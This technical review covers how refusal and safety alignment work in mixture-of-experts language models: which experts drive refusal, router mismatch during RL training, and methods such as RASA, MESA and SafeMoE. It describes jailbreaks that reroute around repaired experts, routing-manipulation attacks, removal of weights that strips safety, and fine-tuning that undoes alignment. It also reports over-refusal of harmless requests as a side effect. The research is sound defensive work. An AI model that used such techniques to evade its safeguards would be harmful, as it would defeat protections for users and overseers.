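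The test was demanding because both groups contained only experts whose signals had looked promising in an initial screen. Routing statistics might do better at distinguishing useful experts from the thousands of others. The researchers also counted only the top-ranked expert for each token, which may poorly reflect what the layer does. In gpt-oss-20b, the four chosen experts held about 15% of the routing probability, only slightly more than the 12.5% they would hold if the router weighted all experts equally. When Marbut and colleagues counted all the chosen experts instead of only the first, much of the apparent concentration disappeared.

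#### Refusal outside the experts

Comparing results with and without a system prompt hints at where the rest of the signal comes from. When Marbut and colleagues interfered with the experts at a fixed location, either one at a time or all together, they achieved 76% of the whole-layer effect without a system prompt and 46% with one. The gap narrows to roughly 56% against 42% after subtracting the requests that the models answered anyway.

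One possible reason, proposed by Marbut and colleagues, is that the experts store refusal behavior learned in training, while attention brings in instructions from the system prompt. They did not test this explanation. Testing it would require isolating attention's contribution in the same way.

### Why the evidence fits both explanations

The router's selection of an expert may correlate with refusal for many reasons besides safety. The refusals that Fayyaz and colleagues used were stock sentences such as "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that", while the harmful answers were ordinary prose on many subjects. An expert that handles apologies or negation would run more often on the refusals even if it had no influence over the decision to refuse. Many experts do seem to handle narrow linguistic functions like these, so some of the highest-scoring ones may specialise in the wording of refusals.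 Favouring them could still produce more refusals, because a model that begins with an apology is likely to go on to refuse.

The groups that Lai and colleagues identified have a similar weakness. A jailbreak differs from the plain request in length, style and framing, and the router could be responding to any of these. Neither group's definition excludes experts that are also heavily used on harmless text. Lai and colleagues found that routing on harmless requests resembled routing on plain harmful ones, so some of the supposed safety experts may belong to the small set that the router uses for almost everything.

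Disabling an expert avoids the problem of correlation, but it can damage the model's general abilities. Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, found that removing just 3 of Qwen3-30B's 6,144 experts made it produce repetitive, uninformative text. Its average score on nine tests fell from 70.2% to 55.0%, and its school mathematics score from 89.6% to 42.4%. Whatever the subject of the text, these experts produce extremely large values that attention in later layers relies on.

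A model that produces gibberish isn't refusing, so a simple count of refusals would record this damage as a loss of safety. Lai and colleagues report refusal rates after disabling experts but no test of general ability. The same problem can arise even with a gentler change. When Marbut and colleagues interfered with one expert's signal at the fixed location in gpt-oss-20b, 59% of the model's replies neither refused nor gave a real answer. They classified these replies separately instead of counting them as successful attacks.

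The evidence for topic-based routing also has a gap, because expert overlap averaged over all layers can look very stable even when a few experts change. Qwen3-30B uses 8 experts in each of 48 layers, or 384 in total, for each token. If 12 safety-critical experts ran whenever it refused, and 12 others replaced them whenever it complied, the two answers would still share 372 of their 384 experts, or 7.75 of the 8 in an average layer. In *RASET*, Zhang and colleagues measured an overlap of 7.18 for a later version of this model, which leaves plenty of room for such a change.

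Changing a model's behaviour without changing its routing shows that different behaviour does not require different routing, but the router may still play a part when the model refuses on its own.

Both explanations could be partly right. The router might send a question about explosives to experts that specialise in chemistry, some of which have learned to refuse during safety training. Those experts would be safety-critical for that subject, but the router would have selected them because the question involves chemistry. The balance may also differ between models. Mixtral has only eight large experts in each layer, so any one of them may be less likely to specialise in refusal than an expert in gpt-oss-20b, which has 32 per layer.

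### Controls that would separate them

Comparing the suspected experts with random ones is a weak control. Su and colleagues found that removing random experts from Qwen3-30B barely changed its average score (70.4% against 70.2%). Most experts can be removed individually with little effect, so almost any important group will stand out against a random sample, whether it matters for refusal or for producing text at all. A better control would use experts that run as often as the suspected ones and carry similar weight in the output.

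Tests of general ability help to rule out broad damage. When Su and colleagues removed 10 critical experts from DeepSeek-R1, its average score on difficult science, mathematics and programming tests fell from 75.6% to 1.8%. Dahlke and colleagues disabled 10 experts in the same model without damaging its MT-Bench score, so those experts must have a more specific role. However, a general test might miss damage to one subject.

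Harmless prompts on the same topic can reveal that damage. *RASET*, for example, pairs a request to break into a government database with a request to protect one. If the suspected experts control refusal, disabling them should change the answer to the harmful request and leave the harmless answer as good as before. If they handle computer security, both answers should get worse. The comparison also needs to cover several subjects. Disabling experts identified using requests about fraud should affect refusal of requests about violence if those experts control refusal in general, but should have little effect on it if they only handle finance.

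Researchers also need to compare refusal with compliance on the same request, to hold the topic fixed, and to vary the wording of both answers, so that they don't mistake experts that handle apologies for experts that handle safety. None of the studies above combined a well-matched set of experts, harmless prompts on the same topic and a test of general ability in one experiment. Until a study does, the evidence supports the claim that some experts matter more than others for refusal in some models, but it is too weak to show that the router treats safety as a separate task.

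### Dense models also concentrate refusal

There is good evidence that dense models don't spread refusal more evenly than sparse ones, so concentration is probably not a special danger of sparse models. Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction in a chat model's internal vectors was necessary and sufficient for refusal. A vector can have a larger or smaller component along this direction, as with the directions that store concepts in superposition. Suppressing this component largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

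*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, reviews two of the main later findings that complicate this picture. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues (2025) found separate directions for recognising harm and for refusing, so a model can still register a request as harmful while a jailbreak suppresses its refusal. This separation resembles the division between detectors and control experts that Lai and colleagues proposed for sparse models, but it appears in networks without experts.

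*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) examined 11 sets of prompts that call for different kinds of refusal, including dangerous requests, incomplete questions and tasks beyond the model's abilities. In three dense models, each kind had its own direction. Any two directions typically had a similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Yet strengthening any of them had almost the same effect on how often the model refused, and the choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal. When the safety direction was suppressed, the models still declined roughly 30 to 50% of the prompts that were incomplete or beyond their abilities.

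A direction doesn't show which parameters produce it, because every layer adds to the same vector. Studies of individual weights are more relevant to whether particular experts produce refusal. Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, found that about 3% of the weights in dense Llama 2 chat models were critical for safety. Without those weights, the models lost their safety behaviour but kept their general usefulness.

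*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) identified an even smaller set of weights for a different behaviour, the ability to write a harmful answer after refusal has been bypassed. In the dense models studied, this ability depended on about 0.0005 to 0.001% of the parameters, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with eight billion. Removing these weights sharply reduced harmful answers and left most other abilities largely intact, although the models followed instructions less well and refused more harmless requests. Weights identified from one type of harm, such as malware, also mattered for others, such as hate speech.

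Their controls are stronger than those in most of the work on experts. Removing random weights of similar size, or the weights ranked just below the chosen ones, did not have the same effect. The method alone does not explain the effect, because it did not separate factual knowledge from other abilities in the same way. Harmful generation was easier to separate in models after alignment training than before it. This suggests that training a model to refuse may itself produce concentration, with or without a router.

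The percentages from dense and sparse models are hard to compare. The 12 experts make up about 0.2% of the experts in Qwen3-30B, a smaller share than the 3% of weights that Wei and colleagues identified. But disabling the 12 experts left most refusals in place, while removing the 3% of weights destroyed the models' safety. Researchers can also select weights individually, whereas disabling an expert removes millions of weights at once, many of which may have nothing to do with refusal.

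Sparse models differ from dense ones mainly in having a router, which can leave out a critical expert. No prompt can make a dense model skip its critical weights, so the same concentration of refusal could be more dangerous in a sparse model. Lai and colleagues saw different experts become prominent under jailbreaks, but jailbreaks also work on dense models, which have no router. In their tests, jailbreaks lowered the refusal rate from 92.6% to 64.8% in the dense Qwen3-32B and from 93.6% to 45.2% in the sparse Qwen3-30B. Routing could explain the sparse model's extra 21-point drop, but the dense model also uses about ten times as many parameters on each token, and a single pair of models can't separate the two effects.

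## Training a mixture-of-experts model to be aligned

Developers usually teach a model to refuse by fine-tuning it on examples of good answers, including refusals, and then applying reinforcement learning. Both methods come from dense models, where every example can adjust every parameter. In a sparse model, the router determines which experts learn from each token, and training can change the router as well as the experts.

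### How much safety data each expert sees

The routed experts in a layer divide the safety data among themselves. To illustrate, suppose a developer has 10 million tokens of safety examples and a model like K3, which Kimi built to run 16 of 896 routed experts in each layer. The average expert then learns from

10,000,000 × 16 / 896 ≈ 179,000 tokens

The 10 million is an assumption, not Kimi's figure, but the proportion is the same for any amount. In a dense model, every feed-forward network would learn from all 10 million. A 100-token example produces 1,600 expert assignments in each layer, so the average expert receives fewer than two of the 100 tokens.

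Attention and the shared experts, which make up about half of K3's active parameters, are trained on all 10 million. If refusal depends mainly on these components, limited coverage of the routed experts matters less.

Routing is also uneven, so few experts receive close to the average number of tokens. If half of the assignments went to 45 experts, or 5% of the layer, each of those would be trained on about 1.8 million tokens and each of the other 851 on about 94,000. Balancing the load gets harder in very sparse models. Microsoft's Sigma-MoE-Tiny activates one of up to 96 experts per layer for each token, and the *Sigma-MoE-Tiny Technical Report* (2025) notes that the usual balancing penalty tends to stop working in the lower layers at that sparsity.

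Experts that learned little from the safety data are a danger mainly when they receive harmful requests in an unusual style or language.

Evidence from pretraining suggests that narrow data coverage can hurt. Jha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, trained sparse and dense models on text repeated up to 1,024 times. Among the smallest models, the dense ones tolerated about eight repetitions, while sparse ones with the same number of active parameters got worse from about four and fell behind the dense models at 32. The damage increased with sparsity. Routing became stable early in training, so each expert kept training on much the same small set of tokens and overfitted to them.

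Safety datasets are far smaller than pretraining datasets, and developers may train on them several times, so experts could memorise particular refusals instead of learning when to refuse. This is an extrapolation, because Jha and colleagues did not study safety training. They found that randomly switching off parts of the network during training reduced the problem, and that with a strong form of this, sparse models beat dense ones even after more than 64 repetitions of the data.

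### When the answer and the update use different experts

Reinforcement learning has a further problem in sparse models. Usually, a fast program called the inference engine generates several answers to each prompt, and each answer receives a reward. A second program, the training engine, recalculates the probability of every token in those answers and adjusts the model's parameters to make the better answers more likely. GRPO, a common algorithm, compares each answer's reward with the rewards of the other answers to the same prompt.

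The model that learns from an answer is not exactly the model that wrote it. Developers often split a large batch of answers into smaller ones and update the parameters after each, so the later answers come from an outdated version. The two engines also round numbers differently. To correct for these differences, the training engine can multiply each token's contribution by a ratio, which is the token's probability under the model in training divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, write this ratio for a sparse model in a form equivalent to

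w = π_new(y | c, e_new) / μ_old(y | c, e_gen)

= [π_old(y | c, e_old) / μ_old(y | c, e_gen)] × [π_new(y | c, e_new) / π_old(y | c, e_old)]

Here y is the token and c is the text before it. The inference engine calculates μ and the training engine calculates π. "Old" marks the parameters used to generate the answer, "new" marks the current parameters, and each e stands for the experts chosen in that calculation. The first bracket is the difference between the engines, and the second is the difference caused by updating the parameters. A dense model has no e terms, but in a sparse model, a change of expert can abruptly change either bracket.

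Suppose a layer runs one of two experts, A and B. The inference engine scores them 1.001 and 1.000 and picks A. The training engine has the same parameters, but its rounding gives 1.000 and 1.001, so it picks B. If the next token has a probability of 0.6 with A and 0.2 with B, the ratio of training probability to inference probability is 0.2/0.6, or 0.33. The token then counts for a third of what it should, although no parameter has changed. If the engines had made the opposite choices, it would count for three times what it should. The update also adjusts B, which wasn't used to generate the token, and leaves A unchanged.

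Such mismatches are common. In *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-30B answer 2,048 mathematics problems on an inference engine, then ran the same text through a training engine. About 10% of routing decisions differed, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer. The gap between the two engines' probabilities, measured by KL divergence (zero for identical distributions), was 0.0015, compared with 0.0006 for a dense model from the same family.

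Most of these differences are small, since swapping one of eight experts only partly changes a layer's output. But they can grow during training. In one GRPO run that collapsed, the engines came to differ by more than a factor of two on over 10% of tokens.

### Ways to stabilise the updates

One remedy is to correct whole answers instead of single tokens. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, argue that since the reward applies to the whole answer, the correction should too. For an answer of n tokens, their algorithm, GSPO, uses

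s = (π_new(answer) / π_old(answer))^(1/n)

*Towards Stable and Effective Reinforcement Learning for Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) points out that GSPO's ratio s is the geometric mean of the token ratios, so errors in opposite directions cancel and one bad token hardly affects a long answer. If one token in 10,000 has a ratio of 3 and the rest have a ratio of 1, s is about 1.0001. GSPO skips a good answer if s is above 1.0004 and a bad one if s is below 0.9997, so it would not skip this answer.

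Zheng, Liu and colleagues found that a single update changed roughly 10% of the experts that Qwen3-30B used for the same answer. GRPO could not train the model properly without extra help, whereas GSPO trained it stably and reached higher scores with the same computation. GSPO's importance ratio may not be the reason, because *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) removed the ratio from a version of GSPO, keeping only the rule for skipping answers, and Qwen3-30B learned about as well.

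#### Replaying the original routes

Ma and colleagues address the mismatch directly with rollout routing replay (R3), which records which experts the inference engine chose and makes the training engine use the same ones. The training engine still calculates how much weight each chosen expert gets, so the router can keep learning. In the two-expert example, training would use A even though B now scores slightly higher. Replay halved the KL divergence between the engines, to almost the dense model's level, and slowed training by only about 3%.

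The table gives the best average score on four mathematics tests during runs of up to 180 steps. All runs start from the same fine-tuned version of Qwen3-30B.

| Updates per batch | Method | Best average score | Step of collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | GRPO | 48.8 | 120 |
| 8 | GSPO | 66.8 | none |
| 8 | GSPO with R3 | 69.0 | none |
| 1 | GRPO | 62.2 | 60 |
| 1 | GRPO with capped ratios | 66.2 | 105 |
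| 1 | GRPO with R3 | 71.8 | none |

Replay also prevented a collapse in training on software engineering tasks and raised the score there from 31.8% to 38.6%.

However, replay trains the model with experts that its current router might not choose, so it optimises a slightly different model from the one people will use. Zheng, Lin and colleagues tested this trade-off in experiments that took hundreds of thousands of GPU hours. With one update per batch and a correction for the difference between engines, R3 brought no gain. With two updates, replaying the training engine's own earlier choices worked better than R3, but with four or eight, R3 worked best. They suggest that their single-update result differs from Ma and colleagues' because the earlier runs were short and used an inference engine with higher numerical precision.

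#### Dropping the answers that drifted most

In October 2026, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Router Drift Control*, made a case against replay. They showed mathematically that an expert chosen by the current router but not by the original one gets no direct training from that token under replay. Their alternative keeps the current routing and discards the answers whose routing has changed most. For each answer y, the drift score is

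D(y) = (1/L) Σₗ ½ Σₑ | u_gen(l, e) − u_train(l, e) |

L is the number of MoE layers, and u is the share of the answer's assignments in layer l that went to expert e, measured separately during generation and training. If a layer with two experts splits an answer's tokens 60/40 during generation and 50/50 during training, its score is 0.1. The method drops the 8% of answers with the highest scores, comparing only answers of similar length.

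Jin and colleagues tested filtering on Qwen3-30B. They first ran generation and training at the same time, so many answers came from outdated parameters. On two years of AIME, a mathematics competition, filtering combined with capped ratios averaged 65.4%, against 59.9% for capped ratios alone and 60.9% for R3. On logic puzzles, R3 scored slightly higher than the combination, at 53.9% against 53.0%. When generation and training alternated, filtering helped most with many small updates per batch, where it raised the logic score from 78.2% to 86.1%. With one update per batch, its results were mixed.

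The fairest test compares filtering against capped ratios alone, because R3 ran without capped ratios. The experiments also leave some doubt about why filtering works. The drift score compares totals, so it does not change when two tokens swap experts. Jin and colleagues compared four methods, but none discarded a random 8% of answers, which would have shown how much the score contributes.

Some training software already uses replay. *Miles v0.1* (2026), a technical report from the company RadixArk, describes a system that keeps routing identical between generation and training. RadixArk used it to train GLM-5.2, a 744-billion-parameter model, on coding tasks.

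#### What this means for alignment training

These experiments used mathematics, logic and programming tasks, where a program can check the answer. None of them measured refusal or honesty, so applying their results to alignment is an inference. The inference is reasonable because reinforcement learning for refusal could use the same engines and the same ratio. A distorted ratio might matter even more for refusal, since the first token often determines whether a model refuses.

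Fixes designed for long proofs may also need adjusting for short refusals. In a 50-token refusal, a single token with a ratio of 3 raises s to about 1.022, far above GSPO's limit of 1.0004, so training would skip a good refusal instead of reinforcing it.

### Safety gains that come from rerouting

Even stable training may leave unsafe experts unchanged. Suppose expert A tends to comply with a jailbreak and expert B tends to refuse. Safety training can teach A to refuse, or it can change the router so that the jailbreak goes to B. Both lower the training loss, but after rerouting, a new jailbreak that reaches A will still work. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this rerouting an alignment shortcut and proposes a method, RASA, to prevent it.

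RASA starts with pairs of prompts that make the same harmful request. The model refuses the plain version but answers the jailbreak. For each expert, the method calculates

Δ = P(expert runs | jailbreak) − P(expert runs | plain request)

An expert that runs for 30% of jailbreak tokens and 10% of plain ones scores 0.2. RASA selects the highest-scoring 10 to 15% of experts for repair. Liang and colleagues call these experts safety-critical, meaning that they need to learn refusal, not that they already provide it.

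Training then alternates between two steps. The first freezes the router and trains the selected experts to refuse the jailbreaks, using varied wording so that they don't memorise one stock refusal. The second freezes the experts and trains the router to treat each layer's jailbreaks more like the plain requests. Because only one part trains at a time, changes in routing can't mask an expert's failure to learn.

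After training on three kinds of jailbreak, Qwen3-30B gave harmless responses to all the test prompts of each kind, up from between 4% and 9%. OLMoE reached between 98% and 100%. Scores on general tests such as school mathematics stayed about the same or rose. But refusals of harmless requests that look dangerous also rose, from 5% to 24% for Qwen3-30B and from 17% to 24% for OLMoE. Fine-tuning all the parameters led to far more of these refusals, at rates of 50% to 97%.

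Training against one kind of jailbreak did not always protect against others. When Liang and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B only on jailbreaks that use persuasion, it responded harmlessly to 0% of jailbreaks of one other kind and 6% of the third. After training on all three kinds, OLMoE responded harmlessly to 87 to 99% of new harmful requests.

#### Restoring the original routes

Liang and colleagues tested whether ordinary fine-tuning relies on rerouting. They made the trained versions of OLMoE process each jailbreak with the experts the original model would choose. The models then used their own routing to write their answers. The table shows the share of harmless responses.

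| Jailbreak | Original model | All parameters fine-tuned | Same, with original routes | RASA | RASA, with original routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlipAttack | 47% | 99% | 61% | 100% | 94% |
| DeepInception | 10% | 100% | 54% | 100% | 96% |
| Persuasion | 24% | 100% | 55% | 100% | 96% |

With the original routes, the fully fine-tuned model lost 38 to 46 points, while RASA lost 4 to 6. This is good evidence that ordinary fine-tuning can make safety depend on the new routing. The weak experts may still have learned something, because about a quarter to a half of the improvement remained. The fully fine-tuned model also still used the selected experts more than 80% as often as the original did.

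The test was also harder on the fully fine-tuned model. Its routing had moved five to nine times as far from the original as RASA's had, so restoring the old routes changed it much more. Its experts may have learned to refuse in the combinations the new router produces, and lost some of that ability when forced back into the old ones. Whatever the cause, attackers could exploit this weakness. Liang and colleagues built an attack that searches for text that makes the model comply while avoiding the repaired experts. It succeeded 85% of the time against the original model, 60% against the fully fine-tuned one and 12% against RASA.

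RASA is much less effective against an attacker who adapts over a conversation. A version designed for such attacks raised the share of harmless outcomes from 20% to between 45% and 55%.

### Spreading safety over more experts

In *MESA*, a paper at the ICML machine learning conference, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) raise a different concern, that safety depends on too few experts. They counted how often the router chose each expert and found that it sent general prompts to a wide range of experts but safety prompts to a narrow group. Switching off the 5 or 10 experts most active on safety prompts usually lowered safety scores more than switching off random ones.

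These counts measure how concentrated the use of experts is, but safety may not be concentrated in the same way. A set of harmful requests probably varies less than a set of mathematics, code and general questions, so the router could use fewer experts for it even if none specialised in refusal.

Sun and colleagues then tried fine-tuning different groups of experts. Training the experts most active on safety prompts improved safety no more than training others, and sometimes less. They think these experts had little left to learn. Training rarely used experts harmed general ability. They therefore favour experts in the upper-middle of the ranking, and score each expert's suitability as

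Φ(f) ∝ (f + α)(100 − f)²

Here f is the expert's rank in percent, with the most-used expert at 0, and α adjusts how strongly the formula penalizes the most-used experts. With α = 20, the value they use for DeepSeek-V2-Lite, suitability peaks at f = 20. The most-used expert scores 78% of the peak, an expert at f = 50 scores 68%, and one at f = 90 scores 4%. An expert's cost C is 1/Φ.

#### Optimal transport

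Choosing the cheapest experts outright could disrupt the model's routing. MESA instead uses optimal transport, a branch of mathematics about moving a quantity from one distribution to another at the lowest cost. It looks for new shares π of the routing that minimise

Σᵢ πᵢCᵢ + ε · KL(π ‖ P)

P is the original routing, and ε sets how strongly the method penalizes departures from it. If the shares only have to add up to one, the best share for each expert is proportional to Pᵢ · exp(−Cᵢ/ε). Suppose two experts receive 80% and 20% of the safety tokens, and their costs are 1 and 0. With ε = 1, the shares become about 60% and 40%.

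MESA first uses this calculation to select experts for safety training, with extra conditions on the totals. It then uses the calculation to set a target for the router on each safety prompt. On general prompts, the cost is zero, so the target is the original routing. MESA trains the selected experts and the router together.

The table compares the result with ordinary fine-tuning and GRPO. WildJailbreak and Strata are sets of jailbreaks, GSM8K tests school mathematics, and HumanEval tests programming. All figures are percentages, and higher is better.

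| Model and training | WildJailbreak | Strata | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, original | 43.4 | 70.5 | 56.0 | 42.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 77.7 | 92.0 | 16.2 | 31.1 |
| GRPO | 44.1 | 64.0 | 59.1 | 37.8 |
| MESA | 90.9 | 95.0 | 66.1 | 42.1 |
| Qwen3-30B, original | 75.3 | 88.0 | 96.7 | 92.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 95.0 | 88.5 | 65.6 | 89.0 |
| GRPO | 94.4 | 96.0 | 96.4 | 88.4 |
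| MESA | 97.7 | 99.0 | 96.4 | 94.5 |

MESA's advantage is large for DeepSeek-V2-Lite but much smaller for Qwen3-30B. On Qwen3-30B, GRPO came within about three points of MESA on both safety tests and preserved more of the model's ability than MESA on a second programming test (76.0% against 69.4%) and on difficult science questions (52.0% against 49.5%). This is some direct evidence that standard reinforcement learning can make a sparse model safer, at least in a modest training run. The main comparison also does not include harmless requests that look dangerous, so some of MESA's safety gain could come from refusing too much.

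Keeping general prompts on their original routes seems to matter a lot for preserving ability. When Sun and colleagues trained the selected experts and the router of Qwen3-30B without the routing targets, the model's GSM8K score fell to 49.2%, compared with 96.4% when they used the targets.

### Whether these methods train the right experts

Both methods select experts by how often the router uses them, but in experiments by Marbut and colleagues, such counts were poor predictors of an expert's effect on refusal. *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts* (2026) cites an earlier finding that Mixtral's routing often depends more on syntax than on subject matter. RASA compares plain requests with jailbreaks, as Lai and colleagues did, so its score may likewise reflect a jailbreak's style.

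RASA's own results raise some concern because its selection of experts depends partly on noise. In OLMoE, 86 to 96% of the selected experts were in the first four of 16 layers. The average difference in routing between jailbreaks and plain requests was about as large in the later layers, but routing in the early layers varied more from batch to batch, so those experts ranked highest. However, a slower method that estimates each expert's influence on the output chose roughly three quarters of the same experts, compared with about one in eight expected by chance, and training the experts it chose worked almost as well.

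Liang and colleagues also reset the selected experts in OLMoE to their original parameters, which cut harmless responses from 100% to 31%. Resetting random experts cut them only to 92%, but RASA trains only the experts it selects, so resetting most of the random ones changed little or nothing. When the researchers copied the repaired experts into the original model, harmless responses rose from 10% to 74%, so these experts can supply much of the safety. They may not have been the original source of the problem, however, because training can teach refusal to experts that previously had no special role in it.

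The choice of experts may matter more for preserving a model's usefulness than for making it safe. Liang and colleagues reported that training random experts instead damaged general ability and led to more refusals of harmless requests. Sun and colleagues tried three ways of selecting experts in Qwen3-30B. WildJailbreak scores stayed between 91.9% and 92.4%, while GSM8K scores ranged from 37.7% to 49.2%. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, however, WildJailbreak scores also varied with the selection method, from 70.5% to 83.1%.

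The two studies also differ on how fragile ordinary fine-tuning is. Sun and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V2-Lite with an attack that manipulates its routing one token at a time. The attack never succeeded against MESA or the fully fine-tuned model, but it succeeded 22.7% of the time after GRPO. The RASA study used different models and attacks, so both results could be right, but fine-tuning every parameter may not generally produce the alignment shortcut.

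For now, the case for controlling the router during safety training is stronger than the case for any particular way of choosing experts. Methods that control the router also have different routing goals. RASA steers jailbreaks back towards the routes that plain requests take, while MESA sends safety prompts to more experts. Nobody has yet compared the two on the same model with the same attacks.

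## What later fine-tuning does to a sparse model's alignment

People who download a model can keep training it after its developer has aligned it. A company might fine-tune an open-weight model to summarise customers' calls or to turn plain questions into database queries. Some developers of closed models sell fine-tuning as a service, in which customers upload examples and the developer runs the training. A common method that needs few computing resources is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's matrices and learns a small correction to some of them. In *Defending MoE LLMs Against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment*, Kim, Song and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OLMoE, which has 6.9 billion parameters, with a LoRA correction of only about one million.

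### Why harmless data can weaken refusal

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's parameters to make the new examples more likely. If none of those examples contains a harmful request, the training loss doesn't penalize a change that improves performance on the new task but weakens refusal. Dense models have this problem too. Qi and colleagues showed in 2024 that training on ordinary data could undo part of a model's alignment even when the user didn't intend it.

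Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Backfires*, fine-tuned four dense models and four sparse relatives on mathematics problems. After training on GSM8K, the rate of harmful answers to harmful requests rose by an average of 6.5 percentage points for the dense models and 3.6 for the sparse ones. In a control, they trained the models only to copy parts of the problems' text, and the rate hardly changed. The damage therefore came from learning to reason about the problems, and not simply from exposure to new text. Yan and colleagues also found that neurons important for safety changed more during mathematics training than other neurons did, which suggests that reasoning and refusal partly share neurons.

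In a further test, they rewrote a set of longer worked solutions in two ways. One version encouraged lazy reasoning, such as looking for easy confirmation of a first guess, and the other removed it. The table shows the percentage-point change in the rate of harmful answers, with the dense model first.

| Dense and sparse pair | GSM8K | Long solutions, careful | Long solutions, lazy |
|---|---|---|---|
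| Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-30B | +8.7 / −0.1 | −5.7 / −2.1 | +22.2 / +21.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, Phi-3.5-MoE | +5.8 / +0.7 | −6.8 / −0.7 | +21.3 / +5.7 |
| Mistral-7B, Mixtral | +11.3 / +14.2 | +0.3 / +29.2 | +7.7 / +36.0 |
| OLMo2-1B, OLMoE | +0.3 / −0.4 | +1.0 / −0.7 | +0.3 / +4.6 |

Yan and colleagues conclude that sparse models are less vulnerable, and the GSM8K results for three of the four pairs support this. But Mixtral did worse on GSM8K than any other model, and its dense relative did worse than any other dense model. The safety training both received from their developer could explain this better than sparsity does. Mixtral also accounts for most of the sparse models' average rise on GSM8K, which would be 0.1 points without it instead of 3.6. With Mixtral included, the sparse models did worse on average than the dense ones on both sets of long solutions.

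### Routing drift

Sparse models could also lose safety in a way that dense models cannot, because fine-tuning may change which experts the router picks for a harmful request. Kim and colleagues measure this routing drift with the KL divergence between the router's old and new probabilities:

drift(x) = Σᵢ pᵢ · ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Here x is a harmful request, pᵢ is the probability the original model's router assigns to expert i at the last token of the request, and qᵢ is that probability after fine-tuning.

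In the toy router with four experts, raising expert 4's score from 0.5 to 1.1 gives a drift of only 0.024, although it pushes expert 1 out of the top two. Raising expert 3's score from 2 to 4 gives a drift of 0.37, about 15 times as much, but the layer still picks experts 3 and 1. Only their weights change. The size of the drift score alone therefore doesn't show whether a model still uses its safety-critical experts.

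Kim and colleagues tracked drift and harmfulness while fine-tuning OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite on two datasets. One had 5,500 harmless instructions, and the other had 5,000 dialogues to summarise mixed with 500 harmful examples. They measured harmfulness as the share of answers to harmful requests that a classifier labelled unsafe. Drift and harmfulness both rose even with the harmless data, and rose much more when the data included harmful examples.

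The two measures were strongly correlated in all three models. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the correlation was measured over training. Any two quantities that grow during training will be correlated, as height and vocabulary are in a child.

#### A penalty on drift

Kim and colleagues' method, SafeMoE, penalises this drift during fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning starts, SafeMoE records how the original model routes 100 harmful requests. Training then alternates between the user's task and a step that pulls the routing of those requests back towards the record. To compute the penalty, SafeMoE divides the router's scores by a number τ before measuring the drift, then averages the drift over all requests and layers. A small τ concentrates the penalty on the top experts. In the toy router, τ = 0.5 raises the leading expert's probability from 61% to 84%, so the remaining experts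 count less towards the penalty. SafeMoE needs no examples of good refusals, and it lengthened OLMoE's training by about 2%.

The table shows harmfulness scores in percent. In the mixed data, about 9% of the examples are harmful.

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Original model | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned with SafeMoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | Summaries, mixed | 0 | 62 | 5 |
| OLMoE | Database queries, mixed | 0 | 64 | 17 |
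| Qwen1.5-MoE | Summaries, mixed | 3 | 49 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Summaries, mixed | 0 | 70 | 1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | All harmful | 2 | 84 | 7 |
| Qwen3-30B | All harmful | 1 | 67 | 4 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | All harmful | 2 | 83 | 2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | All harmful | 7 | 79 | 3 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | All harmful | 7 | 78 | 8 |

These effects are large, and the models lose little performance on the users' tasks. OLMoE's summarisation score was 48.9 with the penalty and 49.3 without it. The best of four rival methods, all designed for dense models, left OLMoE's harmfulness at 13% on the same data. The scores do not measure whether the models also began to refuse harmless requests that look dangerous, a common side effect of safety training.

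SafeMoE works only if whoever runs the fine-tuning chooses to apply its penalty. A company that sells fine-tuning can add the penalty to every customer's job, and a careful user can add it when fine-tuning a model themselves, but someone who has downloaded a model to make it unsafe will leave it out.

#### Does drift cause the loss of safety?

The penalty's success leaves open whether routing drift caused the damage. In the main experiments, LoRA changed only the attention matrices, not the router or the experts, so routing drifted only because the router received different vectors from attention. Those vectors could have weakened refusal directly, with drift as a side effect.

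The penalty has the same ambiguity. To restore OLMoE's routing probabilities over 64 experts, training must keep 63 independent readings of the vector close to their original values in each of 16 layers. If the signal that marks a request as harmful overlaps with those readings, the penalty will protect it whether or not the choice of experts matters. Applying a similar penalty to a dense model, with 64 arbitrary readings in place of router scores, would help distinguish the two explanations. Kim and colleagues also trained all of OLMoE's parameters and cut harmfulness from 58% to 2%, but this does not resolve the ambiguity because the penalty could again act on everything that feeds the router.

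A more direct test is to change only the fine-tuned model's routing. Kim and colleagues report this test in the slides for *SafeMoE*, the version of their work presented at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2026. When they gave a fine-tuned model the original model's routing weights, it became less harmful. This is the best evidence that routing drift causes some of the damage. Liang and colleagues saw the opposite effect in safety-trained models, which became less safe when their earlier routes were restored. However, a classifier that looks for unsafe answers will count nonsense as safe, so Kim and colleagues' result would be stronger with a check that the model still wrote sensible text.

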